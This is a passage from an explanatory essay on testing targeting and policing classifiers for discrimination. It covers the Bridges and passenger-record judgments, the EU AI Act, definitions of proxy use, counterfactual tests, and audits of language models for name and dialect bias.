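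The force could not have obtained the missing numbers from its deployments because, to protect privacy, it immediately deleted the data of almost everyone who did not match. The court accepted this but said that the software might still be biased and needed testing. A force could test it separately, for example on photographs of volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it had recorded.

Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that facial recognition can have higher error rates for groups that are poorly represented in its training data. He could not say whether this software had that problem, because he had no access to its training data. A manager at the supplier, Paul Roberts, replied that the exact make-up, size and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He would say only that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities.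 Jain answered that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias.

The judges declined to decide which expert was right. They said the supplier's secrecy was perhaps "understandable", but held that it did not enable the police to fulfil a duty that was theirs alone. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. It had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. A buyer that accepts a supplier's confidentiality terms therefore has to find another way to check for bias.

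The judgment does not require a supplier to publish its training data. For many purposes a buyer would not need it, because a well-designed test measures error rates directly, while balanced training data does not guarantee that they are equal. The court did not specify what testing would be enough. Its remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and it did not find that the software discriminated. The equality duty can thus compel a police force to investigate, but a force that investigates properly may still decide how much weight to give the results.

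### Passenger data and self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with opacity more directly in a judgment of June 2022, in case C-817/19, brought by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains. The case concerned passenger name records, the booking details that airlines hold. Under an EU directive, a unit in each member state screens these records for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the records with police databases or with "pre-determined criteria", and a staff member must review each hit before the unit passes it on.

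The directive forbids criteria based on race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and several other attributes. The Court held that this ban covers indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of these attributes at a particular disadvantage. Criteria may refer to specific conduct in preparing for and making a journey, and they must reflect exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. Authorities must review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives.

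The Court then held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, including its criteria and the weight given to each. Its reasons can be set out in four steps:

1. The workings of such technology are opaque, so it may be impossible to tell why the program produced a hit.
2. A reviewer who cannot tell why a person was flagged cannot meaningfully check the hit.
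3. The person flagged cannot effectively challenge the result in court, and in particular cannot argue that it was discriminatory.
4. The system may therefore deprive that person of the right to an effective judicial remedy.

Taken literally, the ban does not cover a classifier that developers train once, examine and then leave unchanged. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as aimed at limiting self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria, which could include some training before deployment. The argument from opacity also applies to many unchanging models, since a large neural network is hard to understand whether or not anyone retrains it. But the Court was concerned about results that nobody can explain, so a developer who could reliably explain an unchanging model's hits would have a good answer to that concern.

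The Court of Justice gave human reviewers a larger role than the judges in *Bridges* did. Reviewers must look for discriminatory results as well as mistakes, and must not pass on a hit if they have reason to believe the processing was discriminatory. A reviewer who sees one hit at a time may miss a discriminatory pattern. But the Court also required units to keep records of all their processing, including the human reviews, and a supervisor could check these records for such a pattern.

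The authorities need not reveal the criteria to a passenger during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

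### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended it, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus left the Act's bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation unchanged, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

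The Act prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. A program that scored all residents from their age, contacts and home district would probably fall under the ban. One that ranked existing suspects in a burglary case probably would not, even if some of its features were proxies for ethnicity. A developer might try to escape the ban by adding some verifiable fact to the assessment, so that it no longer relied solely on profiling or personal traits.

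The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or age. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement, so it protects people much less from police use of these systems than its opening words suggest.

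The EU AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. The Cardiff watch list, which included every suspect in the area, would not have met this standard, although the Act does not bind British police.

For other uses, the Act relies on duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many law enforcement tools. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes these law enforcement tools.

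The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A police force that uses the same facial recognition product as an army is still bound by the Act, because the product is then not used exclusively for those purposes. A system like Lavender would be outside the Act even if an EU member state built it.

### Testing for an attribute requires data about it

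To test a classifier for religious bias, a police force needs to know people's religion, but data protection law restricts collecting this information. The restriction is justified because a state could use a register of people's religion to persecute them. Under the passenger data directive, for example, units must exclude discriminatory results but must also delete any passenger data that reveals race or religion.

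Guessing the attribute is a poor substitute for knowing it. Suppose a classifier flags 3 percent of a minority and 1 percent of everyone else, and an evaluator guesses membership from surnames, but only half of the people assigned to the minority belong to it. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the flags, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 2 percent for the supposed minority and miss half of the difference. If the classifier itself uses surnames, the guesses could instead exaggerate the difference.

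The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds Article 4a to the AI Act. The original Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. The new article extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, including police forces, and to developers and users of other AI systems. Parliament and the Council intended the permission to apply before the postponed high-risk duties, so that developers could prepare.

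The article permits the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict and document access to the data, protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. For the newly included organisations, the article permits testing but expressly does not require it. The UK equality duty, by contrast, can require a police force to seek the information.

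These safeguards also make independent verification harder. Article 4a bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the sensitive data. Read strictly, this would prevent a police force from giving its test data to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could design a test for the force to run, but would have to trust the force to run it properly and report the results honestly. Once the force deleted the data, nobody could repeat the same test to settle a dispute.

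## What it means to rely on an attribute or its proxy

A developer who says that a targeting classifier does not rely on religion could mean that the data has no column for religion, that changing a person's recorded religion does not change their score, or that the classifier flags members of every religion at the same rate. A classifier can meet one of these descriptions and fail another, so an evaluator has to establish which one the developer means before choosing a test.

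### Five senses of reliance

A classifier can rely on a protected attribute in at least five senses:

1. Input: the attribute is one of the features the classifier takes in.
2. Direct dependence: the output changes when only the recorded attribute changes.
3. Proxy use: a feature or internal quantity associated with the attribute influences the output.
4. Association: the output differs statistically between groups, for example because the classifier flags one group more often.
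5. Label influence: the attribute affected which people the developers labelled as targets in the training data.

Direct dependence is possible only if the attribute is an input. Apart from that, the senses separate easily, as these invented classifiers show:

| Classifier | Input | Direct dependence | Proxy use | Association | Label influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a column for religion but gives it no weight | Yes | No | No | No | No |
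| Flags all users of prepaid phones, which one group uses more | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scores people on features related to religion, then uses a different threshold for each religion to flag equal shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Infers religion from home district, then flags equal shares of each religion for different reasons | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Learns from informers who reported only one religion's members, but has only features unrelated to religion | No | No | No | No | Yes |

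Somebody could hide discrimination by building a classifier that infers religion but still flags an equal share of each group. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) describes a bank that uses postcodes to favour white applicants, and masks this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. An army could similarly put only the minority in danger while keeping flag rates equal, by flagging minority members whose phones are active and majority members who have left the country.

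Label influence alone does not harm a group if no feature is related to the attribute, because the classifier then cannot reproduce the pattern in the labels. Real data almost always contains features related to the attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) therefore treats biased labels and proxies as separate problems, which a developer may have to fix separately.

### A classifier with no data on the group

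Bruun and Bo give the example of a system whose developers assume that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy and overlook how common the cards are among migrant workers. In a hypothetical district of 2,000 migrant workers and 8,000 residents, 1 percent of each group are fighters. There, 80 percent of migrant civilians, 20 percent of resident civilians and 90 percent of fighters in each group use prepaid phones. The classifier flags everyone with a prepaid phone and has no data on who is a migrant.

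| | Migrant workers | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Fighters | 20 | 80 |
| Civilians flagged | 1,584 | 1,584 |
| Fighters flagged | 18 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 80% | 20% |
| Precision | 1.1% | 4.3% |

A migrant civilian is four times as likely as a resident civilian to be wrongly flagged by the classifier. An evaluator who only counted errors would miss this difference, because the classifier wrongly flags exactly as many migrants as residents.

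This happens because a prepaid phone is much weaker evidence against a migrant than against a resident. Having one multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by the share of fighters who have one, divided by the share of civilians who do. For migrants that ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, which is almost no evidence. For residents it is 90/20, or 4.5. A classifier without data on who is a migrant can only use the share for all civilians in the district, which is 32 percent. It therefore multiplies the odds for everyone with a prepaid phone by 90/32, or about 2.8.

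No army could lawfully attack people based on a flag that is wrong more than 95 percent of the time, but the same problem arises when the phone is one piece of evidence among many. Suppose a migrant and a resident both have prepaid phones, and other evidence, unrelated to phones or migration, puts each one's chance of being a fighter at 50 percent. The classifier without group data raises both estimates to 74 percent. One with group data would raise the migrant's to only 53 percent and the resident's to 82 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent, only the first classifier flags the migrant.

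### The case against blindness

Researchers call withholding a protected attribute from a classifier *blindness*, or *fairness through unawareness*. The usual objection is that this fails because other features contain the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls this "redundant encodings", a term from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. The prepaid phone example raises a different objection. The classifier does not infer who is a migrant, and migrants suffer because it cannot take their situation into account.

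There is evidence of this in lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 loans from a US online platform whose model excluded race and gender. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. The platform earned an annual return of 9.1 percent on loans to women and 8.3 percent on loans to men, which suggests that it charged women too much. It earned 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

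To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained their own blind model on the platform's features, because the platform withheld its internal risk score. The model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though US fair lending law forbids lenders from using them. The audit inferred race and gender from names, so its group figures are approximate. Unlike a lender, which learns who defaulted, an army often never learns who was a fighter. The same errors can still arise outside lending, because a blind model will misjudge a group whenever the same features indicate something different for its members.

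Including the attribute does not always help the group the law is meant to protect. In the lending audit, it would have lowered women's estimated risk but raised that of Black borrowers. In the prepaid example, it helps migrants only because they are no more likely than residents to be fighters. If an armed group recruited mainly from one minority, a classifier with data on ethnicity could raise the score of every member of that minority, including civilians.

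A developer could instead remove the proxies as well, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. Without the phone feature, the classifier would treat migrants and residents alike. Removing the feature would lose almost no evidence about migrants, for whom the phone was nearly uninformative, but it would discard useful evidence about residents.

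The law may prohibit the more accurate classifier. A resident flagged by that classifier could correctly object that it would not have flagged a migrant with identical records, because its output depends directly on migrant status. Under the test that SIPRI draws from human rights law, an army could reply that the difference has an objective justification, because the phone is stronger evidence against a resident. If the migrants share an ethnic origin, a European police force generally could not use that defence, because it does not cover direct discrimination. Making a classifier ignore an attribute is therefore a poor way to protect a group from errors, but the law may still require it.

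### Capacity and use

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a feature's *capacity* to act as a proxy from its *use* as one, which the word "proxy" tends to merge. A feature has this capacity to the extent that someone could work out the protected attribute from it, and it is used if it influences the output. Capacity depends on the data and the population, while use also depends on the model.

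A feature can reveal race without being used as a proxy for it. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that uses applicants' postcodes. In their example, postcodes w1 and w2 are mostly white, and b1 and b2 are mostly Black. If the bank approves applicants from w1 and w2, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. If it instead approves applicants from w1 and b1, perhaps because both are suburbs, postcode reveals race just as well, but the bank's distinction is unrelated to race. Weerts and colleagues make the same point about photographs. A network could probably predict skin colour from them, but that does not prove that a particular face recognition system uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

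An evaluator can measure a feature's capacity to reveal the attribute by trying to predict the attribute from it. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) does this for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors read police reports with information about race removed. The study trained models to predict from the remaining information whether the person arrested was non-white. It also measured how well the models could rank cases within a single county, since a prosecutor already knows the make-up of the local population. Tests of a targeting classifier need the same precaution, because a feature that only reveals someone's region can appear to reveal their ethnicity when measured across a whole country.

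A feature's capacity to act as a proxy is not enough reason to forbid it, because nearly every feature has some such capacity. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor tries enough measures and subpopulations to accuse almost any feature of being a proxy. The result can also change with the population. In his example, a possible proxy is uncorrelated with the attribute in the world and in the state of Georgia, but strongly correlated with it in the United States and in Atlanta. The relevant population may be unclear if a company sells the classifier worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta.

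"Use" also has more than one meaning. In the narrow sense, a classifier uses a feature if its output changes when the evaluator changes that feature and holds the rest fixed. In the broad sense, which Tschantz takes from work by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, the other features may change as they would in the world. Suppose a classifier ignores a person's recorded home district but scores them by the phone mast they connect to most. Changing the recorded district does not change the score, so the classifier does not use it in the narrow sense. But if the person moved to another district, their phone would connect to another mast and their score could change, which would count as use in the broad sense. A classifier can also use a feature in the narrow sense but not the broad one, when the feature affects the score by two routes that cancel out.

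### A definition with thresholds

Datta and colleagues combine capacity and use in a definition that an evaluator can calculate, and leave the question of justification to somebody else. It works as follows:

1. Divide the model, written as a program, into an inner computation and a remainder that takes the result of the inner computation as an input. The inner computation might be a single test, such as "has a prepaid phone", or a combination of features.
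2. Measure how strongly the inner result is associated with the protected attribute.
3. Measure how much the inner result influences the final output.
4. If the association is at least ε and the influence at least δ, the model has proxy use, and the inner computation is the evidence of it.
5. Ask a "normative judgment oracle", meaning a human expert or other authority, whether this use is appropriate. The model exhibits proxy discrimination only if the answer is no.

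For an inner result *X* and a protected attribute *Z*, the association is

> 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* for someone who knows *Z*, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions because a model with enough inputs can predict almost any attribute, so a one-way test would condemn most models. A full postcode may reveal race, for example, but race does not reveal the postcode.

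To measure influence, the evaluator draws two people at random, replaces the classifier's intermediate result for the first person with the one for the second, and checks whether the classifier's output for the first person changes. The influence is the probability that it does.

In the prepaid example, the association between the phone and migrant status is about 0.12. The influence is about 0.44, which is the probability that exactly one of two randomly chosen people has a prepaid phone. The classifier has proxy use if both thresholds are 0.1, but not if the threshold for association is raised to 0.2.

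It is hard to choose a reasonable threshold. Weerts and colleagues examined a US census dataset with a field for each person's relationship to the householder. Of 22,047 people recorded as husbands or wives, all but four had the expected sex. Weerts and colleagues think a court would almost certainly treat this link as inextricable. Yet applying the formula to their counts gives an association with sex of only about 0.15 for the whole field, because more than half of the people were neither husbands nor wives. The association between sex and being recorded as a husband is about 0.21. A threshold set comfortably above the prepaid phone's association would therefore come close to missing "husband" as a proxy for sex.

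The definition also depends on how the developer wrote the program. Datta and colleagues first tried to define proxy use from a model's inputs and outputs alone, and listed four properties that such a definition should have:

- A model that is influenced by the attribute itself has proxy use.
- Replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it does not remove the proxy use.
- Adding an input that has no effect makes no difference.
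- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

They proved that no such definition can have all four, because the effect of a proxy can cancel out when the model is viewed only as a function from inputs to outputs. Examining the program's steps avoids this problem but requires full access to the model, and a dishonest developer could rewrite the program to conceal a proxy. They exclude deliberate evasion from their claims. Their detection algorithm can also miss a large number of weak proxies that are influential only in combination, which is a serious gap for a classifier with hundreds of features.

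### Four difficult features

It matters where a feature's predictive power comes from, because a feature such as dialect may predict who is a fighter solely through its correlation with ethnicity. Suppose that 3 percent of an ethnic minority's 1,000 members are fighters in an armed group, compared with 1 percent of the other 9,000 people. The minority's dialect is spoken by 900 of its members and 300 other people. Within each ethnic group, speakers are no more likely to be fighters than non-speakers. In the whole population, however, 2.5 percent of speakers are fighters, compared with about 1 percent of non-speakers, so a classifier without data on ethnicity would learn to treat the dialect as a sign that someone is a fighter.

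The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like this, where a feature is useful because of its link to the protected attribute. An evaluator can check for this by retraining the model with ethnicity included. If the weight on dialect then disappears, dialect was a proxy for ethnicity. Tschantz cautions that the result can depend on the training method. When two features are equally informative, one common method divides the weight between them, so each can look like a proxy for the other.

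Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, relying on the prepaid phone is not proxy discrimination. Migrants are no more likely than residents to be fighters, so migrant status cannot explain why the phone is predictive. Yet migrant civilians have a false positive rate of 80 percent, which would support a claim against a police force for indirect discrimination. The definition helps find a disguised ethnic criterion, but it would be dangerous as the only test.

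Dialect can reveal more when combined with another feature, as attendance and age do together in the boys' school example. Tschantz notes that the language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant when the country is also known.

An average can hide what happens to a small group. Suppose that a religious minority makes up 1,000 of a district's 10,000 people, and that 50 of its members, and nobody else, attend a particular shrine. A classifier flags everyone whose phone is at the shrine during prayers. By Datta and colleagues' measures, the association with religion is only about 0.03 and the influence about 0.01, because most people never go near the shrine. The classifier would pass under any ordinary threshold, although it flags people for worshipping and all of them belong to one religion.

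In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test that would catch this. The test looks for the value or range of a feature at which the share of group members is highest, instead of averaging over everyone. At the shrine that share is 100 percent. For less extreme cases, Sharma adjusts the threshold to the size of the group, because a uniform threshold would protect small minorities least. If every feature had to reach a share of 95 percent to count as a proxy, it would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that made up half of the population, but by 614 for one that made up 3 percent.

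Searching for small pockets also produces false alarms. In the census data, all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would infer an inextricable link from so few people, especially since a country can have several ethnic groups. The link between attending worship and religion is obvious without such statistics. Weerts and colleagues include places of worship among the locations that may be inextricably linked to a protected attribute.

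Carrying a rifle can be direct evidence of hostile conduct rather than a proxy for ethnicity. Tschantz makes a similar point about genetic tests for the variant that causes sickle cell anaemia. The variant is associated with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease. Under one definition he discusses, a feature is a proxy only if the protected attribute predicts the outcome better than the feature does. Carrying a rifle would not normally qualify as a proxy, because it predicts whether someone is fighting better than ethnicity does.

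That conclusion is less safe in a hunting community. If 90 percent of fighters carry rifles, against 45 percent of civilians in the community and 3 percent of civilians elsewhere, carrying a rifle multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 2 in the community and by 30 outside it. The rifle is evidence in both places, but a classifier that gives it the same weight everywhere will endanger the hunters. SIPRI describes how training data that characterises the enemy as groups of young men with weapons could lead a system to misidentify men who are hunting or celebrating with gunfire. The developer may be able to reduce the problem without recording ethnicity, by adding the season, the place and what the men do with the rifles as inputs.

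Sex is a protected attribute that can itself be a proxy for something the army may lawfully look for, which reverses the usual relationship. If an armed group has no women, sex can rule women out but is weak evidence that any man is a fighter. The reported check on Lavender's targets is an example. A classifier that uses sex depends on it directly whatever the purpose, so a test for direct dependence cannot distinguish using sex to protect women from using it to treat men as suspects.

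Removing sex from a classifier's inputs would not necessarily stop the classifier from relying on it. Datta and colleagues removed gender from the census data and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree split first on the relationship field, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

### When a lawful indicator is also a forbidden proxy

Barocas and Selbst observed that a criterion can be relevant to a decision and also reliably reveal membership of a protected group. A useful check is how much the army can learn from an indicator about people *within* each group. The army learns nothing from dialect in the example above, so dialect's only contribution is to identify ethnicity. The rifle remains informative among hunters, though less so. The prepaid phone is informative about residents and almost useless for migrants, which is a reason to stop counting it against migrants or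 to drop it.

Passing this check does not make an indicator lawful. Fighters might attend one shrine more often than other members of their religion, which would make attendance informative within the group. But attendance would still not prove that a worshipper was a fighter, just as it did not for the shopkeeper who attended a minority's prayers. A report that the men at the shrine were loading mortars would be different, because it describes hostile conduct that people of any religion could engage in. The closer an indicator is to the conduct that makes someone a lawful target, the less an army needs to rely on who usually displays it.

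The technical definitions do not specify who should make this judgement. Datta and colleagues assume the oracle exists and give only examples of what it might decide, such as excusing a lender that considers unemployment. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, lets the organisation using the model choose how strong the evidence of group membership must be. He suggests comparing new features with ones that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. In an army, this could entrench existing practice. If officers already accept being a man of military age as an indicator, a new feature that reveals sex less clearly would look acceptable by comparison.

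Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for proxies in American law and proposes comparing the available models. The tool with the weakest total proxy power would be acceptable, and lawmakers could gradually develop caps. A comparison is easier to apply than an absolute threshold, and it would stop a developer from keeping a strong proxy that contributed nothing. But a classifier with less proxy power can do more harm. In the prepaid example, comparing proxy power alone would favour the blind classifier over the one that takes migrant status into account, although the blind one wrongly flags far more migrants.

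Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on local knowledge, even before anyone chooses a threshold. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies relative to background knowledge, and proves that if this knowledge does not mention the protected attribute, no feature counts as a proxy. A developer who has never heard that migrants use prepaid phones will sincerely report that prepaid phone use is a neutral feature. SIPRI suggests involving gender and cultural advisers who know the intended area while developers are still processing data and designing the algorithm. They could supply the missing fact, but they would need enough independence to insist on it.

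Tschantz concludes that there is no firm cutoff for proxy discrimination and says he is in no position to impose one. But a state that fields a targeting classifier needs someone to decide whether the feature stays in. The evaluator can measure the association, the influence and the error rates for each group, but whether the use is justified is a legal judgement, and someone other than the model's developer should make it. That person should also set the thresholds before seeing the measurements. Otherwise, an office that wants to keep the prepaid-phone feature can choose a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1 and report that the classifier uses no proxies.

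## Changing the attribute and comparing the outputs

In a counterfactual test, an evaluator changes a protected attribute in a case and runs the classifier again to see whether it relies on that attribute. If a man's score rises from 72 to 76 when the evaluator changes only his recorded religion, the classifier relies on religion in his case. The test needs only query access, so a buyer or an outside expert can run it without seeing inside the model.

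### The steps of the test

1. Choose cases, preferably a random sample of the people the classifier will score in the field.
2. Copy each case and alter the protected attribute in the copy.
3. Decide which other features should change along with the attribute, and change those too.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs.
5. Report the rate of change, which is the share of pairs in which the output changed, and the direction of the changes.

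The rate at which outputs change can differ from the net advantage to one group, as experiments on language models (the systems behind chatbots) show. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white American name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Its answer changed with the name in 5.8 percent of pairs, and white names had a net advantage of 2.1 percentage points.

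McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs in which the answer changed. Here the statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level.

The newer models had either no clear gap or one that favoured Black names by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a gap of only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. Yet every model released after 2023 gave the two applicants different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3 percent. An evaluator who reported only the gap would have missed these differences because they nearly cancelled out.

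Some changes in a model's answers after a name swap may have nothing to do with race, since any new name can alter a language model's answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, includes two controls for this. One replaces a name with another from the same group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". The other submits 500 cases twice without altering them, to measure how often the answer changes anyway. Only changes beyond the rates found in these controls are evidence that the model relies on the attribute.

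The result can also depend on which cases are tested. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models assign emergency calls a police priority from 1 to 5. They wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts in English and Mandarin, each pair differing in one demographic cue, and collected 19,800 outputs. A Muslim name or Islamic dress changed the priority by 0.193 of a level on average, a change of gender by 0.117, and a description of the suspect as a Black man by 0.082. The race pairs compared this description with no mention of race, so they do not show how the models would have treated a suspect described as white.

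Nearly all of the effect came from ambiguous calls, such as one about an abandoned bag. The average shift was 0.207 for ambiguous calls but only 0.015 for violent events in progress, because the models gave the violent events the same high priority regardless of the cue. An evaluator who tested only stabbings and hostage-takings would have found almost no effect. The direction of the shift also varied. In English, the Muslim cue raised the priority of the call about the abandoned bag by 0.385 but lowered the priority of one about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233.

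For a targeting classifier, the ambiguous cases are those near the threshold. Suppose that belonging to a certain religion adds 4 points to a person's score and that the classifier flags anyone who scores 80 or more. Religion then changes the flag only for people who would otherwise score from 76 to 79. If these people are 1 percent of the population, comparing flags will show a change in 1 percent of pairs, while comparing scores will show a change in all of them.

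### What changes along with the attribute

The third step can reverse the result. The classifier in the prepaid-phone example flags everyone who uses a prepaid phone and has no data on who is a migrant worker. If the evaluator changes only the group label, no flag changes. But a migrant would probably have a different type of phone if they were a resident. Among civilians, 80 percent of migrants and 20 percent of residents use prepaid phones, so if phone type changes with the group, changing a civilian from migrant to resident lowers their chance of a flag from 80 percent to 20 percent.

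Both results are correct. Changing only the migrant-status label tests for direct dependence, while letting the phone change too tests for proxy use in the broad sense. A developer could truthfully report that changing migrant status had no effect, but this would badly mislead readers unless the report also listed which features stayed fixed.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the broader test into a formula. A classifier is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

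> P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output *y* and every other value *a′* that the attribute could take. *Ŷ* is the classifier's output, *A* is the protected attribute and *X* stands for the person's other recorded features. *U* stands for background factors that nobody recorded and that none of the recorded features cause. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and recalculating everything that depends on it. Both sides describe the same person, with features *x* and attribute *a*, so the formula requires that this person's chance of each output would be the same in another group.

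To recalculate, the evaluator needs a causal model, which has an equation for each recorded feature showing how it depends on other features and on the background factors. The calculation for a migrant with a prepaid phone has three steps:

1. Abduction: estimate the person's background factors from what the records show.
2. Action: set the group to "resident".
3. Prediction: recalculate the phone and then the flag, keeping the background factors as estimated.

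Suppose the evaluator ranks everyone by how much they dislike phone contracts, from 0 (most) to 1 (least). Migrants use prepaid phones if their rank is below 0.8, and residents do if theirs is below 0.2. A flagged migrant civilian has a rank below 0.8, and would have had a prepaid phone as a resident only if that rank is also below 0.2. The chance of that is 25 percent. An unflagged migrant would certainly not have been flagged as a resident.

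A second model, in which the factors that determine a person's phone as a migrant are unrelated to those that would determine it as a resident, fits the same data equally well. Under this model, both flagged and unflagged migrants would have had a 20 percent chance of being flagged if they had been residents. Both models predict that the overall rate falls from 80 to 20 percent, but they differ on what would have happened to any particular person, and no quantity of phone records could show which is right. Counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals, so this is a serious weakness if a flagged person wants to use it in court.

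Even the overall figure depends on the assumption that being a migrant causes the difference in phone use. If low pay causes it instead, the evaluator has to decide whether a migrant who became a resident would also be better paid.

The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues prove, is to use only features that the attribute does not influence. In the example, this would mean dropping the phone. Another way comes from their illustration of a car insurer, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that uses only the car's colour overcharges members of that race. If it also includes race, it can give colour less weight for that group, and in a simple linear model its prices become counterfactually fair.

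The two versions of the test give opposite results for these insurers. Changing only the recorded race does not affect the first insurer's price, even though that insurer overcharges one race, but it does change the price set by the second, which overcharges no one because of race. An evaluator should therefore determine which version the law requires before running either. European law on direct discrimination would generally forbid a police force from using recorded race as the second insurer does.

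### Names, dialects and descriptions

A police report or an intercepted message may have no field for ethnicity, so the evaluator has to find where the text reveals it. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* lists the cues it checked for in redacted police narratives, including addresses, accents, clothing, religious practices, employment, vehicles, pets and consumer brands. Changing all of these would turn the report into an account of a different event, so most tests change a single cue, usually a name.

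The result can depend heavily on which cue the evaluator uses to signal the attribute. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue shifted the answers. The shifts from the same kind of cue correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users, while those from different cues for the same group correlated at only about 0.66, so the kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested a bias towards Black users and others a bias against them. A clean result for names is therefore weak evidence about a system that processes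 recorded speech, where dialect is the more obvious cue.

A test can also find no bias because it is too insensitive to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five language models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. To find out how large a bias they could have missed, they planted known disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero. Their null result is therefore evidence against large disparities but not small ones. An evaluator could do the same for a targeting classifier by building a copy that adds a few points to the score based on religion and checking that the test detects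 the change.

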